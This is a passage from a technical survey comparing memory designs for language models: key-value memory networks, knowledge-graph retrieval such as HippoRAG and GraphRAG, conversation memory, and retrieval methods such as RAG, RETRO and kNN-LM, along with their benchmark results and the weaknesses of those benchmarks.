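In preliminary tests on film questions, using whole sentences as both key and value gave 52.4% accuracy. Using windows of words around a name raised this to 66.8%, and adding the titles raised it to 74.1%. Marking the central name as distinct from the words around it raised accuracy to 76.9%. The gain from using windows may come partly from the shorter passages rather than from separating key from value.

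### The same questions from three kinds of store

The film questions came from WikiMovies, a dataset that Miller and colleagues built to find out how much the form of the stored facts matters. It has over 100,000 questions, which they made by taking patterns from questions people had written and filling in other names. The network could look for the answers in any of three stores:

- a hand-built knowledge base of triples from film databases, with nine relations such as director, genre and release year;
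- triples that language-processing software had extracted from Wikipedia;
- the opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles.

They kept only the knowledge-base triples whose names also appeared in the articles, so that both sources should contain the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the network's top answer was correct.

| Store | No memory | Memory Network | Key-Value Memory Network |
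|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 54.4 | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| Extracted triples | 54.4 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.4 | 69.9 | 76.2 |

The Memory Network in this comparison joined the key and value in each slot. Separating them added 15.4 points with the knowledge base and about 5 to 6 points with the other stores.

The model without a memory learned to map questions directly to answers. It answered more than half of the test questions correctly, even though none of them appeared in training in any wording, so its weights must have encoded either facts about the films or good ways of guessing. A high score with a store is therefore weak evidence that the facts came from the store, and nobody ran a removal test on the key-value network itself.

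The network answered less accurately from the extracted triples than from the text they came from. Only 56% of the triples' subject–object pairs matched the knowledge base, and a network can't recover a fact that the extraction has lost or garbled. When a question named a writer and asked for a film, accuracy was 97% with the knowledge base, 91% with the text and 72% with the extracted triples.

To see why text was harder than the knowledge base, Miller and colleagues generated artificial articles from the triples. Writing each fact as a sentence from one fixed template lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 82.9%, and varying the templates lowered it to 80.0%. With a single template, replacing film titles with "it" gave 76.0%, and joining facts into longer sentences gave 74.0%. So more than half of the 17.7-point gap between the knowledge base and Wikipedia could come from having to find the subject,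 relation and object in a sentence.

These results favour the knowledge base because the questions came from its own triples, whereas a real user would also ask about things that no triple covers. Each question type also corresponded to a single relation, so even the 93.9% result doesn't measure the ability to chain two facts, as in the Blade Runner example.

### Twenty tasks about simple stories

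The usual test of chaining was bAbI, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program simulates a few people who move between rooms and handle objects, then describes the events with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Each of the 20 tasks isolates one skill. Three tasks require one, two and three supporting facts respectively, and others cover word order, yes-or-no questions, counting, lists, negation, uncertainty, pronouns and time. The rest include simple deduction and induction, relative position and size, finding a route, and explaining why someone acted. A model passes a task if it answers at least 95% of the questions correctly, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary.

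The main memory models scored as follows with 10,000 training examples per task:

| Model | Training | Mean error | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Network | Labelled supporting facts, one task at a time | 3.2% | 2 |
| End-to-End Memory Network | Answers only, one task at a time | 4.2% | 3 |
| End-to-End Memory Network | Answers only, all tasks together | 7.5% | 6 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | Answers only, all tasks together | 3.8% | 2 |
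| LSTM | Answers only, one task at a time | 36.4% | 16 |

When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on all the tasks together, extra hops reduced the mean error from 24.5% with one hop to 10.9% with two and 7.9% with three. The DNC's score is less impressive than it looks because Graves and colleagues chose the best of 20 training runs. *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) gives the DNC's average error across runs as 16.7% and reduces the average to 2.5% with a later variant.

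### Why good scores on bAbI proved so little

A model can do well on some bAbI tasks without using all the information it is supposed to need. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) withheld the real questions from a key-value memory network by training it on stories paired with random ones. It still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. It scored 86% on the task with two supporting facts and 60% on the one with three, where the network given the real questions scored only 39%. For the task on relative size, they scrambled the story instead, and accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. Probably the same objects have much the same relative sizes in every story, so the network could learn those facts in its weights and answer without using the memory.

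The bAbI stories are also unusually easy to read. Graves and colleagues point out that each sentence comes from a simple triple of an actor, an action and its arguments. A key-value network lost accuracy on WikiMovies when facts came as varied sentences instead of triples, but the sentences in bAbI vary little.

Memory networks did badly on real text even when one passage contained the answer. In *Why can't memory networks read effectively?*, Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans (2019) tested one on filling gaps in summaries of medical case reports. It scored an F1 of 16.8, against 52.8 for BiDAF, a reading model without this kind of memory. Always choosing the most frequent medical term in the report scored 19.0.

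They found two main causes. First, the soft read spread its attention too widely. The largest share any passage received averaged only 0.016, so the output was close to an average of the whole report. Second, the final layer had separate trained weights for each of about 567,000 possible answers. Around 60% of the correct answers had never been answers in training, so the network had not been trained to produce them even when they were in its memory. This limits the benefit of storing new facts outside the weights. Making the network copy the answer from the best-matching passage, which deals with both problems, raised F1 to 34.7.

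Šuster and colleagues also cite Chen and Durrett, who found that memory networks had great difficulty learning to combine several pieces of text. The networks performed far worse than other models even when their training specified which passages to attend to.

Progress on bAbI didn't predict progress elsewhere, either. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained 20 question-answering systems on many datasets and compared how the systems ranked on each. Rankings were mostly similar across datasets with human-written questions but different on the bAbI tasks, partly because most systems scored either nearly perfectly or near chance on those tasks. Rankings on a dataset of strung-together triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, were much like those on the human-written datasets, so artificial text wasn't the whole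 problem with bAbI. The Wikidata dataset used several names for each person, place and relation, and when the researchers removed the alternatives, every system scored almost perfectly. bAbI's creators had warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data, and researchers now test multi-step reasoning on much harder questions.

### What became of the design

Transformers still use the soft read with several hops. Chaudhari and Mithal (2019), in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, describe End-to-End Memory Networks as a generalisation of attention from one sequence to a database of facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had also used their network as a language model, with each recent word in its own slot. With seven hops over 200 words, it reached a perplexity of 111 on a standard test, slightly better than an LSTM's 115. Each attention layer in a transformer similarly reads from the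 earlier words and adds the result to a running vector, as in $u^{k+1}=u^k+o^k$. But a transformer does this for every position at once, and each layer computes new keys and values from the output of the layer below.

Current systems replace the word index in Miller and colleagues' first step with retrieval, in which a search system picks a few entries from a large store and a language model reads only those. They can also search again after reading the first results. For the Blade Runner question, such a system could find Ridley Scott's name in the first search and then look up his birthplace.

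## What does organising the memory as a graph add?

In the Blade Runner example, one triple ended at Ridley Scott and another began there, but the key-value memory stored them as unrelated slots and left the network to connect them. A knowledge graph records the connection, so a program can follow it. Many systems that use a knowledge graph still read each triple separately, so they benefit from the tidy format but not from the links.

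### Triples as slots

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) attaches a memory of 1.54 million Wikidata triples to a transformer. All triples with the same subject and relation share a slot. The slot's key is $a=W_a^{\top}[s;r]$, where $s$ and $r$ are learned vectors for the subject and relation, joined end to end, and $W_a$ is a trained matrix. Its value is the set of matching objects.

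To answer "Where was Charles Darwin born?", the model adds a blank to the end of the question and turns the blank's vector into a query. It picks the slot whose key has the largest dot product with the query, ideally (Charles Darwin, born in), and averages the vectors of the objects there to get $f$. It then mixes $f$ with $c$, the answer that the rest of the network would have given:

$$q=\lambda c+(1-\lambda)f$$

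Here $\lambda$ is the model's estimated probability that the memory has no relevant fact. The answer is the entity whose vector best matches $q$.

To check that answers came from the memory and not from $c$, Verga and colleagues removed the facts behind a set of trivia questions from both the memory and the training text. They also dropped practice questions that shared an answer with a test question. The model then got 38.7% right. Adding the missing triples to the memory without further training raised this to 48.0%, about halfway to the 56.5% it scored when it had the facts from the start. A version with no fact memory stayed at 28.6%.

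Getting the model to contradict its training text was harder. When the researchers replaced every answer with a plausible alternative and edited the memory to match, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They overstate this result when they conclude that the model is "still largely able to answer these questions correctly". They attribute the difficulty to the old facts in the model's weights, which conflicted with the edited memory.

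The slots are also not fully separate from the weights, because the model builds their keys and values from entity vectors that it learned by reading Wikipedia. A slot can therefore contain more information than the triple itself contains. A user can add a triple about Darwin, but not about a person who was missing from the training data, because the model has no vector for that person. The limited memory language models of Zhao and colleagues also look facts up by subject and relation.

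### Message passing over part of the graph

QA-GNN (2021) and GreaseLM (2022), both from Stanford University, do use the links. They answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday concepts. For each answer option, QA-GNN retrieves the part of the graph on short paths between the concepts in the question and those in the option. It then adds a node for the question and uses a language model to score how relevant each of the other nodes is.

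A graph neural network then updates all the nodes together over several rounds. In each round, node $v$ receives a message $m_{uv}$ from every neighbour $u$ and adds a weighted combination of the messages to its own vector:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)}=h_v^{(\ell)}+f\Big(\sum_{u}\alpha_{uv}\,m_{uv}\Big)$$

The message depends on the neighbour's vector and on the relation between the two nodes. The shares $\alpha_{uv}$ add up to one, as in a soft read, and $f$ is a small trained network. Information can travel at most one link per round, so in a graph of film facts it would take two rounds to get from Blade Runner through Ridley Scott to South Shields. After the last round, QA-GNN scores the answer option using both the text and the updated graph.

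In QA-GNN, the language model finishes processing the text before the graph network starts, while GreaseLM runs the two side by side. After each of the later layers, GreaseLM mixes the vectors of one special token in the text and one special node in the graph, so each network can influence how the other processes the question.

Both systems can draw on a chain of facts without choosing a single path through it. But editing a triple has a less predictable effect than editing a key-value slot. The edit changes some of the messages, which then pass through several rounds of trained functions, and the language model also influences the answer. The method also needs answer options, because they mark where each path ends.

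### Triples inside a language model's attention

A simpler way to give a language model a set of triples is to write them all into the prompt, but this takes a lot of computation when the set is large. If there are 10,000 triples of 20 tokens each, each attention layer has to compare about 20 billion pairs of tokens. Doubling the number of triples would quadruple the number of pairs.

Microsoft's *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) reduces each triple to one key-value pair per attention layer. For (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw), a ready-made sentence encoder turns "The birthplace of Marie Curie" into one vector and "Warsaw" into another. Trained matrices convert these vectors into a key and a value of the size the language model uses for a token. Every token in the question can attend to every triple as well as to the earlier tokens, but the triples don't attend to each other.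 The number of comparisons therefore grows as $(M+N)N$, where $M$ is the number of triples and $N$ is the number of tokens in the question. The example above needs about 200,000 comparisons, and doubling the number of triples only doubles that.

With enough triples, the memory would outweigh the question in the softmax, so KBLaM multiplies the triples' total contribution by $100/M$ before computing the shares. Training keeps the language model's own weights fixed and adjusts only the new matrices, using synthetic facts generated by another language model. Changing a fact means replacing one key-value pair.

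Wang and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 triples on a single graphics processor, whereas the version with triples in the prompt ran out of memory beyond 200. KBLaM answered about as well as the in-prompt version on invented facts like those in its training. It did worse on facts from the energy company Enron's emails, though still better than with no external memory. They also warn that compressing a value into one vector can lose exact names and numbers, which is a serious weakness in a store of facts. Most of their tests used descriptions, which tolerate paraphrase much better than dates do.

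KBLaM uses the format of a knowledge graph without its links, because its triples can't attend to each other. Wang and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work. Two later designs, *SR-KI* (2025) and *AtlasKV* (2025), build on the same attention scheme, and *AtlasKV* is designed for graphs with a billion facts.

*Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of memory with a search along links. A frozen language model reads a short sentence for each triple, such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" (SFTSV is a tick-borne virus), and the system saves the resulting keys and values. When a question arrives, the system follows links from the entity in the question, picks the most relevant triples and loads their saved keys and values ahead of the prompt. It also puts the original sentences in the prompt as text.

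The experiments compared versions with and without saved vectors, keeping the graph search and sentences the same. In most cases, the vectors added very little. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, exact answers rose from 32.5% to 33.3% with one language model, a difference of one question out of 120. The only clear gain was on 342 questions about drug interactions, where a second language model rose from 13.5% to 33.3%, but the first rose only from 74.3% to 75.4%.

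Graph search had a much larger advantage on the drug questions than elsewhere over ordinary retrieval, which scored close to zero there. A correct answer had to be an exact database code, and Ju and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to badly formed answers. Graph search supplies valid codes to choose from, so the large gap is weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Building a graph from text and searching it

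Most organisations have documents rather than triples. Microsoft's GraphRAG (2024) has a language model extract entities and relations from the documents, then groups closely linked entities into communities and writes a summary of each. To answer a broad question such as "What are the main themes in these reports?", it drafts a partial answer from each summary and combines them. No single passage would contain the answer, so a search for the most similar passage wouldn't find it.

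*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses its graph to find passages instead of summarising them. The paper gives the example of looking for a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease. If one passage says that Professor Thomas is at Stanford and another says that Thomas studies Alzheimer's, a flat store, which scores each passage separately, has no basis for ranking either above passages about other Stanford professors or other Alzheimer's researchers.

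HippoRAG first extracts triples from every passage and links names that seem to be synonyms. It then finds the names in the question, here Stanford and Alzheimer's, and runs personalised PageRank from those two nodes. Each node starts with a score, which is 0.5 for the two named nodes and zero for the rest. At every step, each node passes half its score to its neighbours in equal parts, and the other half returns to the starting nodes:

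$$r\leftarrow \tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,W r$$

Here $p$ holds the starting scores, and $W$ divides each node's score equally among its neighbours. Suppose the graph has five nodes, where Stanford links to Thomas and Lopez, and Alzheimer's links to Thomas and Chen.

| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
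| Thomas | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Lopez | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Chen | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 |

Thomas ends with twice the score of Lopez or Chen because score arrives from both sides. HippoRAG then adds up the scores of the names in each passage. If every link came from its own passage, the two passages about Thomas score 0.5 and the other two score 0.417, so the reader model gets both halves of the answer from a single search. (The full system also gives less starting score to names that appear in many passages, which makes no difference here.)

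An extraction error can spoil this result. If the language model had missed the link between Thomas and Alzheimer's, Thomas's score would fall to 0.083 and Chen's would rise to 0.167. The passage about Chen, who has no connection with Stanford, would then rank first.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose multi-hop questions are built around named entities, HippoRAG put 89.1% of the needed passages in its top five, compared with 68.2% for the best flat method tested. The gain was under three points on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set, and HippoRAG did slightly worse than the flat method on HotpotQA. HippoRAG's single PageRank search also did about as well as a language model that searched repeatedly, and ran 6 to 13 times faster.

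### When does a graph beat a flat store?

A fair comparison must give both methods the same documents and the same model to read the results. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From RAG to Memory*, which introduced HippoRAG 2. The new version adds the passages themselves to the graph as nodes, matches the question against whole triples instead of names, and uses a language model to discard irrelevant triples before the search. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one. The first two tests mostly need one fact, and the others need several.

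| Test | No retrieval | Flat | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.9 | 61.9 | 63.3 | 46.9 |
| PopQA | 32.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 48.1 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 38.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.8 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 58.6 |

HippoRAG 2 gained little on single-fact questions and most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the test whose focus on entities suits it best. The seven-point improvement its developers report on multi-hop questions is in finding the right passages. The average gain in F1 on the three multi-hop tests in the table is about four points. GraphRAG scored below the flat store on all five tests, and on Natural Questions it did worse than the same reader with no documents.

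Since HippoRAG 2's own developers ran this test, independent results carry more weight. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared seven systems that organise text into graphs or trees with flat retrieval, on old novels and on medical guidelines. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Questions | Flat | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
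| Novels, complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Medicine, single facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Medicine, complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |

The ten-point gain on complex questions about novels is the best evidence here that a graph can help, because the people who measured it hadn't built the winning system. But the choice of system mattered even more than the choice between graph and flat. On those questions, the seven systems scored from 38.5% to 53.4%, and two of them did worse than flat retrieval. One was the original HippoRAG, which found 88% of the needed evidence, compared with 64% for the flat method, but answered fewer questions correctly. It also retrieved much more irrelevant text, which probably made it harder for the reader model to answer correctly.

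*WildGraphBench* (2026) found a similar split. HippoRAG 2 was the only graph method that beat flat retrieval on single-fact questions, while GraphRAG did best on questions that combine several facts, with 47.6% accuracy. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes the results of earlier comparisons as mixed, with graphs helping more on multi-hop questions than on simple lookup.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, but its comparison is unfair to flat retrieval. On HotpotQA, the best of five graph systems answered 46.7% of questions correctly, against 19.0% for the flat store, but the flat store had to search all of Wikipedia while the graphs contained only the passages supplied with the questions. When both methods searched the same passages in the HippoRAG 2 test, they were 0.2 points apart on HotpotQA. Fan and colleagues also found that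 the gap narrowed from 14.7 to 9.8 points when they replaced a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, current models, which are far more capable, may gain less from a graph than these experiments suggest.

Answer format can also distort a comparison. F1 penalises a correct answer in a long sentence, and *RAGU* (2026) found that asking every system for a short answer changed the results substantially. HippoRAG 2 kept its lead on the hardest multi-hop test but looked less dominant elsewhere. Answer format may also explain why the graph system LightRAG scored only 2.4 on HotpotQA in the HippoRAG 2 paper, while the reader model scored 47.3 without retrieval. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, LightRAG came within about two points of flat retrieval on single facts.

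### What a graph costs to build and to search

A flat store needs one vector per passage, while most graph systems need a language model to read every passage and write out triples, and often summaries. Fan and colleagues found that indexing a million tokens of text cost $2.85 and took 1.2 hours with HippoRAG 2, and cost $13.19 and took 1.7 hours with GraphRAG. LinearRAG, which links entities without extracting relations, had no language-model cost and took 0.7 hours. At those rates, a billion tokens would cost about $2,850 with HippoRAG 2 or $13,190 with GraphRAG. Small collections cost little to index. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues indexed 11,656 passages for under $2.

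Some graph systems also use far more tokens than flat retrieval to answer each question. Xiang and colleagues counted an average of 879 tokens per question on the novels for flat retrieval, 1,008 for HippoRAG 2 and about 331,000 for GraphRAG's search over community summaries. HippoRAG 2's small overhead seems reasonable if people often ask multi-hop questions about the collection. GraphRAG's is hard to justify for looking up facts, although it was designed for broad questions about a whole collection.

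### How much do extraction errors matter?

Language models extract triples much better than the software that Miller and colleagues used in 2016, but they still make errors. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) reports that graph methods didn't consistently beat keyword search on complex documents with text and images. It suggests this may be because the methods add facts to the graph without checking them against what is already there.

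HippoRAG 2 appears to be less sensitive to such errors. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which it had missed at least one needed passage. The graph lacked any phrase from the needed passages within one link of the search's starting points in only 2% of these cases. That figure probably understates extraction errors, because the check would miss a false link or a gap further along the chain. The language model's filter was a bigger problem. In 26% of cases, none of the triples it kept contained a phrase from the needed passages. In half of the cases, at least half of the starting phrases came from the needed passages, but the search still failed to rank all of those passages in the top five.

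Other results also suggest that HippoRAG 2 can tolerate imperfect triples. Using a different language model for extraction and filtering changed the share of needed passages that HippoRAG 2 found by only half a point. *RAGU* likewise reports a difference of one or two points between a small extraction model and a larger one. But removing HippoRAG 2's passage nodes and leaving only the extracted phrases lowered the share found on multi-hop questions from 87.1% to 81.0%.

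This tolerance makes sense because HippoRAG 2 uses triples only to find passages, and the reader model sees the original text. A wrong or missing triple may keep a passage from being found, but it can't change the passage's text. A system that answers from triples or summaries passes any extraction error on to its reader model. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues blame text generated by language models for the poor results of GraphRAG and LightRAG, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

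### Graphs written during use

The graphs described so far were complete before the first question, but MemLLM (2024) trains a language model to write its own triples as it reads. After "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model can produce a command that stores (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Later, before naming her birthplace, it can produce a read command with the object left blank, and a program returns the matching entries. The model's training examples include the correct commands, whereas the Neural Turing Machine has to learn what to write without such examples.

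AI assistants need a similar memory for what users tell them over weeks or months. Mem0, one widely used system, extracts facts from a conversation and compares each with similar facts already stored. According to *GASim* (2026), a language model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one or do nothing. The standard version keeps separate text entries, and a second version stores entities and triples in a graph. Zep uses a graph throughout and tracks when each fact was true. If a user moves from Paris to Lyon, the graph can hold both cities with their dates, so the assistant can answer questions about either period.

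*LiCoMemory* (2025) describes Mem0's graph version as generally more robust on questions about time but more expensive to run. Independent evidence is scarce, because the developers of these systems and their rivals have run many of the tests. *Mnemis* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested Mem0 and Zep on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. A separate language model judged the answers. Mem0 scored 61.3% and Zep 58.5% with one model, and 66.3% and 61.6% with a slightly newer one. Zep did better on one of the four question types and worse on the others. The two products differ in many other ways, so these scores can't show whether the graph helped or hurt. The conversations average only about 16,000 tokens, which current language models can read in full without any memory system.

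The results also vary greatly with the set-up. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), from the developers of another rival to Zep, reports that Zep averaged 7.9 on LoCoMo with one reader model and 18.8 with another on the same measure. A difference that large makes it risky to rank memory systems by scores from different papers.

*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) is a better test of the graph because it compares a graph search with a flat search while keeping the stored memories and the reader the same. The graph search found more of the relevant evidence, which is encouraging, but finding more evidence doesn't always lead to better answers. In the tests on novels, the original HippoRAG also found more evidence than flat retrieval but answered complex questions less well.

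## How do language models read from stores of text and stored activations?

Systems that search a graph or a flat store usually place the text they retrieve in a language model's input. Stored material can also enter the middle layers, as vectors that the model attends to, or change the next-token probabilities at the output. Where the material enters affects how much the model can do with it and how large the store can grow. It has less effect on whether facts remain in the model's weights, as they do in most of these designs.

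### At the input: REALM and RAG

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a model to fill in blanks in sentences with help from a large collection of text such as Wikipedia. A retriever turns the sentence $x$ and every passage $z$ into vectors, and a softmax over their dot products gives each passage a probability $p(z\mid x)$. A second network reads the sentence together with one passage and predicts the missing words $y$. The final prediction is the average over passages:

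$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$$

This is a soft read that averages predictions. Suppose the sentence is "Marie Curie was born in ___" and two passages have retrieval probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, the weighted average is 0.69. Gradient descent then raises the score of any passage that gives "Warsaw" a probability above this average and lowers the rest. Each score changes in proportion to $\left(\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right)p(z\mid x)$, which here is +0.21 for the first passage and −0.21 for the second. The retriever therefore learns which passages to favor without relevance labels.

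In practice the sum covers only the few highest-scoring passages. Training also keeps changing the network that encodes the passages, so the stored vectors go out of date, and Guu and colleagues recomputed all of them every several hundred steps. A worse problem is that if the first retrieved passages are useless, the reading network learns to ignore them, and the retriever gets no signal to improve. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever to find the passage a given sentence came from. They also chose names and dates as the blanks, because a model can often fill other blanks from grammar alone.

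Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, extended the idea to a model that writes whole answers, and their name for it, RAG, now covers almost any system that retrieves text for a language model. Their store held 21 million passages of 100 words. They kept the passage vectors fixed and trained only the query encoder and the generator, which avoids REALM's constant recomputing. One version assumes that a single passage supports the whole answer, and the other averages afresh for each token $y_i$:

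$$p_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i}),\qquad p_{\text{token}}=\prod_i\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the model retrieves two equally likely passages. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. The sequence version gives the whole answer a probability of 0.09, while the token version gives it 0.25, because only the token version can take each token from a different passage. When Lewis and colleagues asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, the token version drew on one passage for "The Sun Also Rises" and another for "A Farewell to Arms".

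On Natural Questions, REALM answered 40.4% of questions correctly and RAG 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. RAG's generator had only 400 million parameters. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes Fusion-in-Decoder as the next step. Fusion-in-Decoder gives the model all the retrieved passages at once instead of averaging separate predictions, so the model can compare passages, which neither of the sums above allows. Systems that paste several passages into a prompt do much the same.

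### In the middle layers: RETRO and Memorizing Transformers

REALM and RAG retrieve once per question. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built a model called RETRO that retrieves again every 64 tokens:

1. It splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens and turns each chunk into a vector with BERT, a ready-made language model whose weights stay fixed.
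2. It finds the stored chunks with the nearest vectors. Each comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its source, since a continuation of similar text may help to predict what comes next.
3. A small encoder turns the retrieved text into vectors.
4. While the model predicts the next chunk, every third layer from the sixth onward does a soft read over those vectors, in addition to ordinary attention over the text so far.

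The fourth step is chunked cross-attention. Each token attends only to text retrieved for the chunk before it, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text. Because BERT never changes, Borgeaud and colleagues could find the neighbours of every training chunk in advance. When the model was in use, searching two trillion tokens took 10 milliseconds.

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted most of the test sets in the Pile, a varied collection of text, better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion). It did no better than an ordinary transformer of its own size on mathematics exercises and technical chat logs, where similar text from elsewhere probably helps little. It answered only 45.5% of Natural Questions correctly, against 51.4% for Fusion-in-Decoder. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) measured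 an average training overhead of less than 25% for the retrieval machinery.

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, stored activations instead of text. Their model reads a long document in segments of 512 tokens. One of its upper attention layers saves the key and value that it computes for each token, and later tokens can search up to 262,000 of these pairs. Each search returns the best 32 matches for a soft read. The layer then combines the result, $V_m$, with ordinary attention over nearby text, $V_c$:

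$$V=g\,V_m+(1-g)\,V_c$$

Training sets a separate gate $g$ for each attention head, and most heads rely almost entirely on the memory. No gradients flow into the stored pairs, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step, though older pairs were computed with slightly outdated weights.

A memory of 8,192 tokens lowered perplexity on long web pages from 17.20 to 14.42. On mathematics papers, a model with this memory matched an ordinary one with five times as many parameters. The gains came mostly from better predictions of rare words, such as names, citations and function names. Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in which the model predicted the name of a lemma in a formal proof, and in eight it had looked up the body of that lemma.

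The model clears this memory at the start of each document, so it is a working memory, like the Neural Turing Machine's.

### At the output: kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the language model itself unchanged. After training, they ran it over a collection of text and saved one entry per token. The key is the model's vector for the preceding text, and the value is the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system uses the model's current vector $q$ as a query and finds the 1,024 nearest keys. Each neighbour votes for its own token, and closer neighbours count for more:

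$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-d(k_i,q)},\qquad p=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the neighbours' prediction. If $\lambda=0.25$, and the neighbours give the right token a probability of 0.8 while the model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.1=0.275$, almost three times the model's own 0.1. In an example from the paper, a sentence about a singer's debut as Micaela breaks off at "in Bizet's". The model gave the next word, "Carmen", a probability of 0.167 and the neighbours gave it 0.624, for a combined probability of 0.28.

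On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, using the store lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, then a record. Adding a cache of recent text lowered it further to 15.79. The store contained only text that the model had already trained on, so the model had evidently not absorbed all the useful information in it. To test whether weights could do the same job, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer until it predicted every training token perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, against 1.9 for the store. Memorising the text was apparently not enough, because the system also has to recognise which old passage resembles the new one, and the model that memorised everything had become worse at that.

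Borgeaud and colleagues point out that when retrieval affects only the output, the retrieved tokens never pass through the model's layers, so the model can't reason about them. This matters for questions that take several steps. Using a fixed $\lambda$, the weight on the store's prediction, also limits what an edit can do. Suppose the model's learned weights give an old answer a probability of 0.9 and a new one 0.05, and an editor changes the store so that every retrieved neighbour supports the new one. With $\lambda=0.25$, the new answer rises to only 0.29, while the old one remains more likely at 0.68.

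Storing a vector for every token also takes a lot of space. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia, while RETRO's index needs 215 gigabytes.

### Does a larger store keep helping?

Khandelwal and colleagues trained two models of the same size, one on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on three billion, which reached perplexities of 19.59 and 15.17. Giving the first model a store of all three billion tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. About half the store was enough to beat the second model, and perplexity was still falling when the store reached three billion tokens. But these models had only 247 million parameters, and a larger one would have learned more from training on the three billion tokens.

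Borgeaud and colleagues tested much larger stores. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-103 for an ordinary transformer and for the same model with RETRO's retrieval layers added. C4 is a collection of web pages, and MassiveText mixes web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia.

| Store | Tokens in store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| MassiveText, 1% | 18 billion | 20.33 |
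| MassiveText, 10% | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| MassiveText, all | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

More text from the same source helped, but four billion tokens of Wikipedia helped more than 18 billion of mixed text, presumably because the test articles come from Wikipedia. The last figure, a perplexity of about 4 on encyclopedia articles, is suspiciously low and suggests copying. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to their filter missing overlaps with the test articles.

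RETRO also beat the ordinary transformer at every model size on Wikipedia articles that people had added or heavily edited in September 2021, after the store was complete, so copying can't explain the whole benefit. The smallest gains were on summaries of news articles, where the article itself contains all the information needed for the summary.

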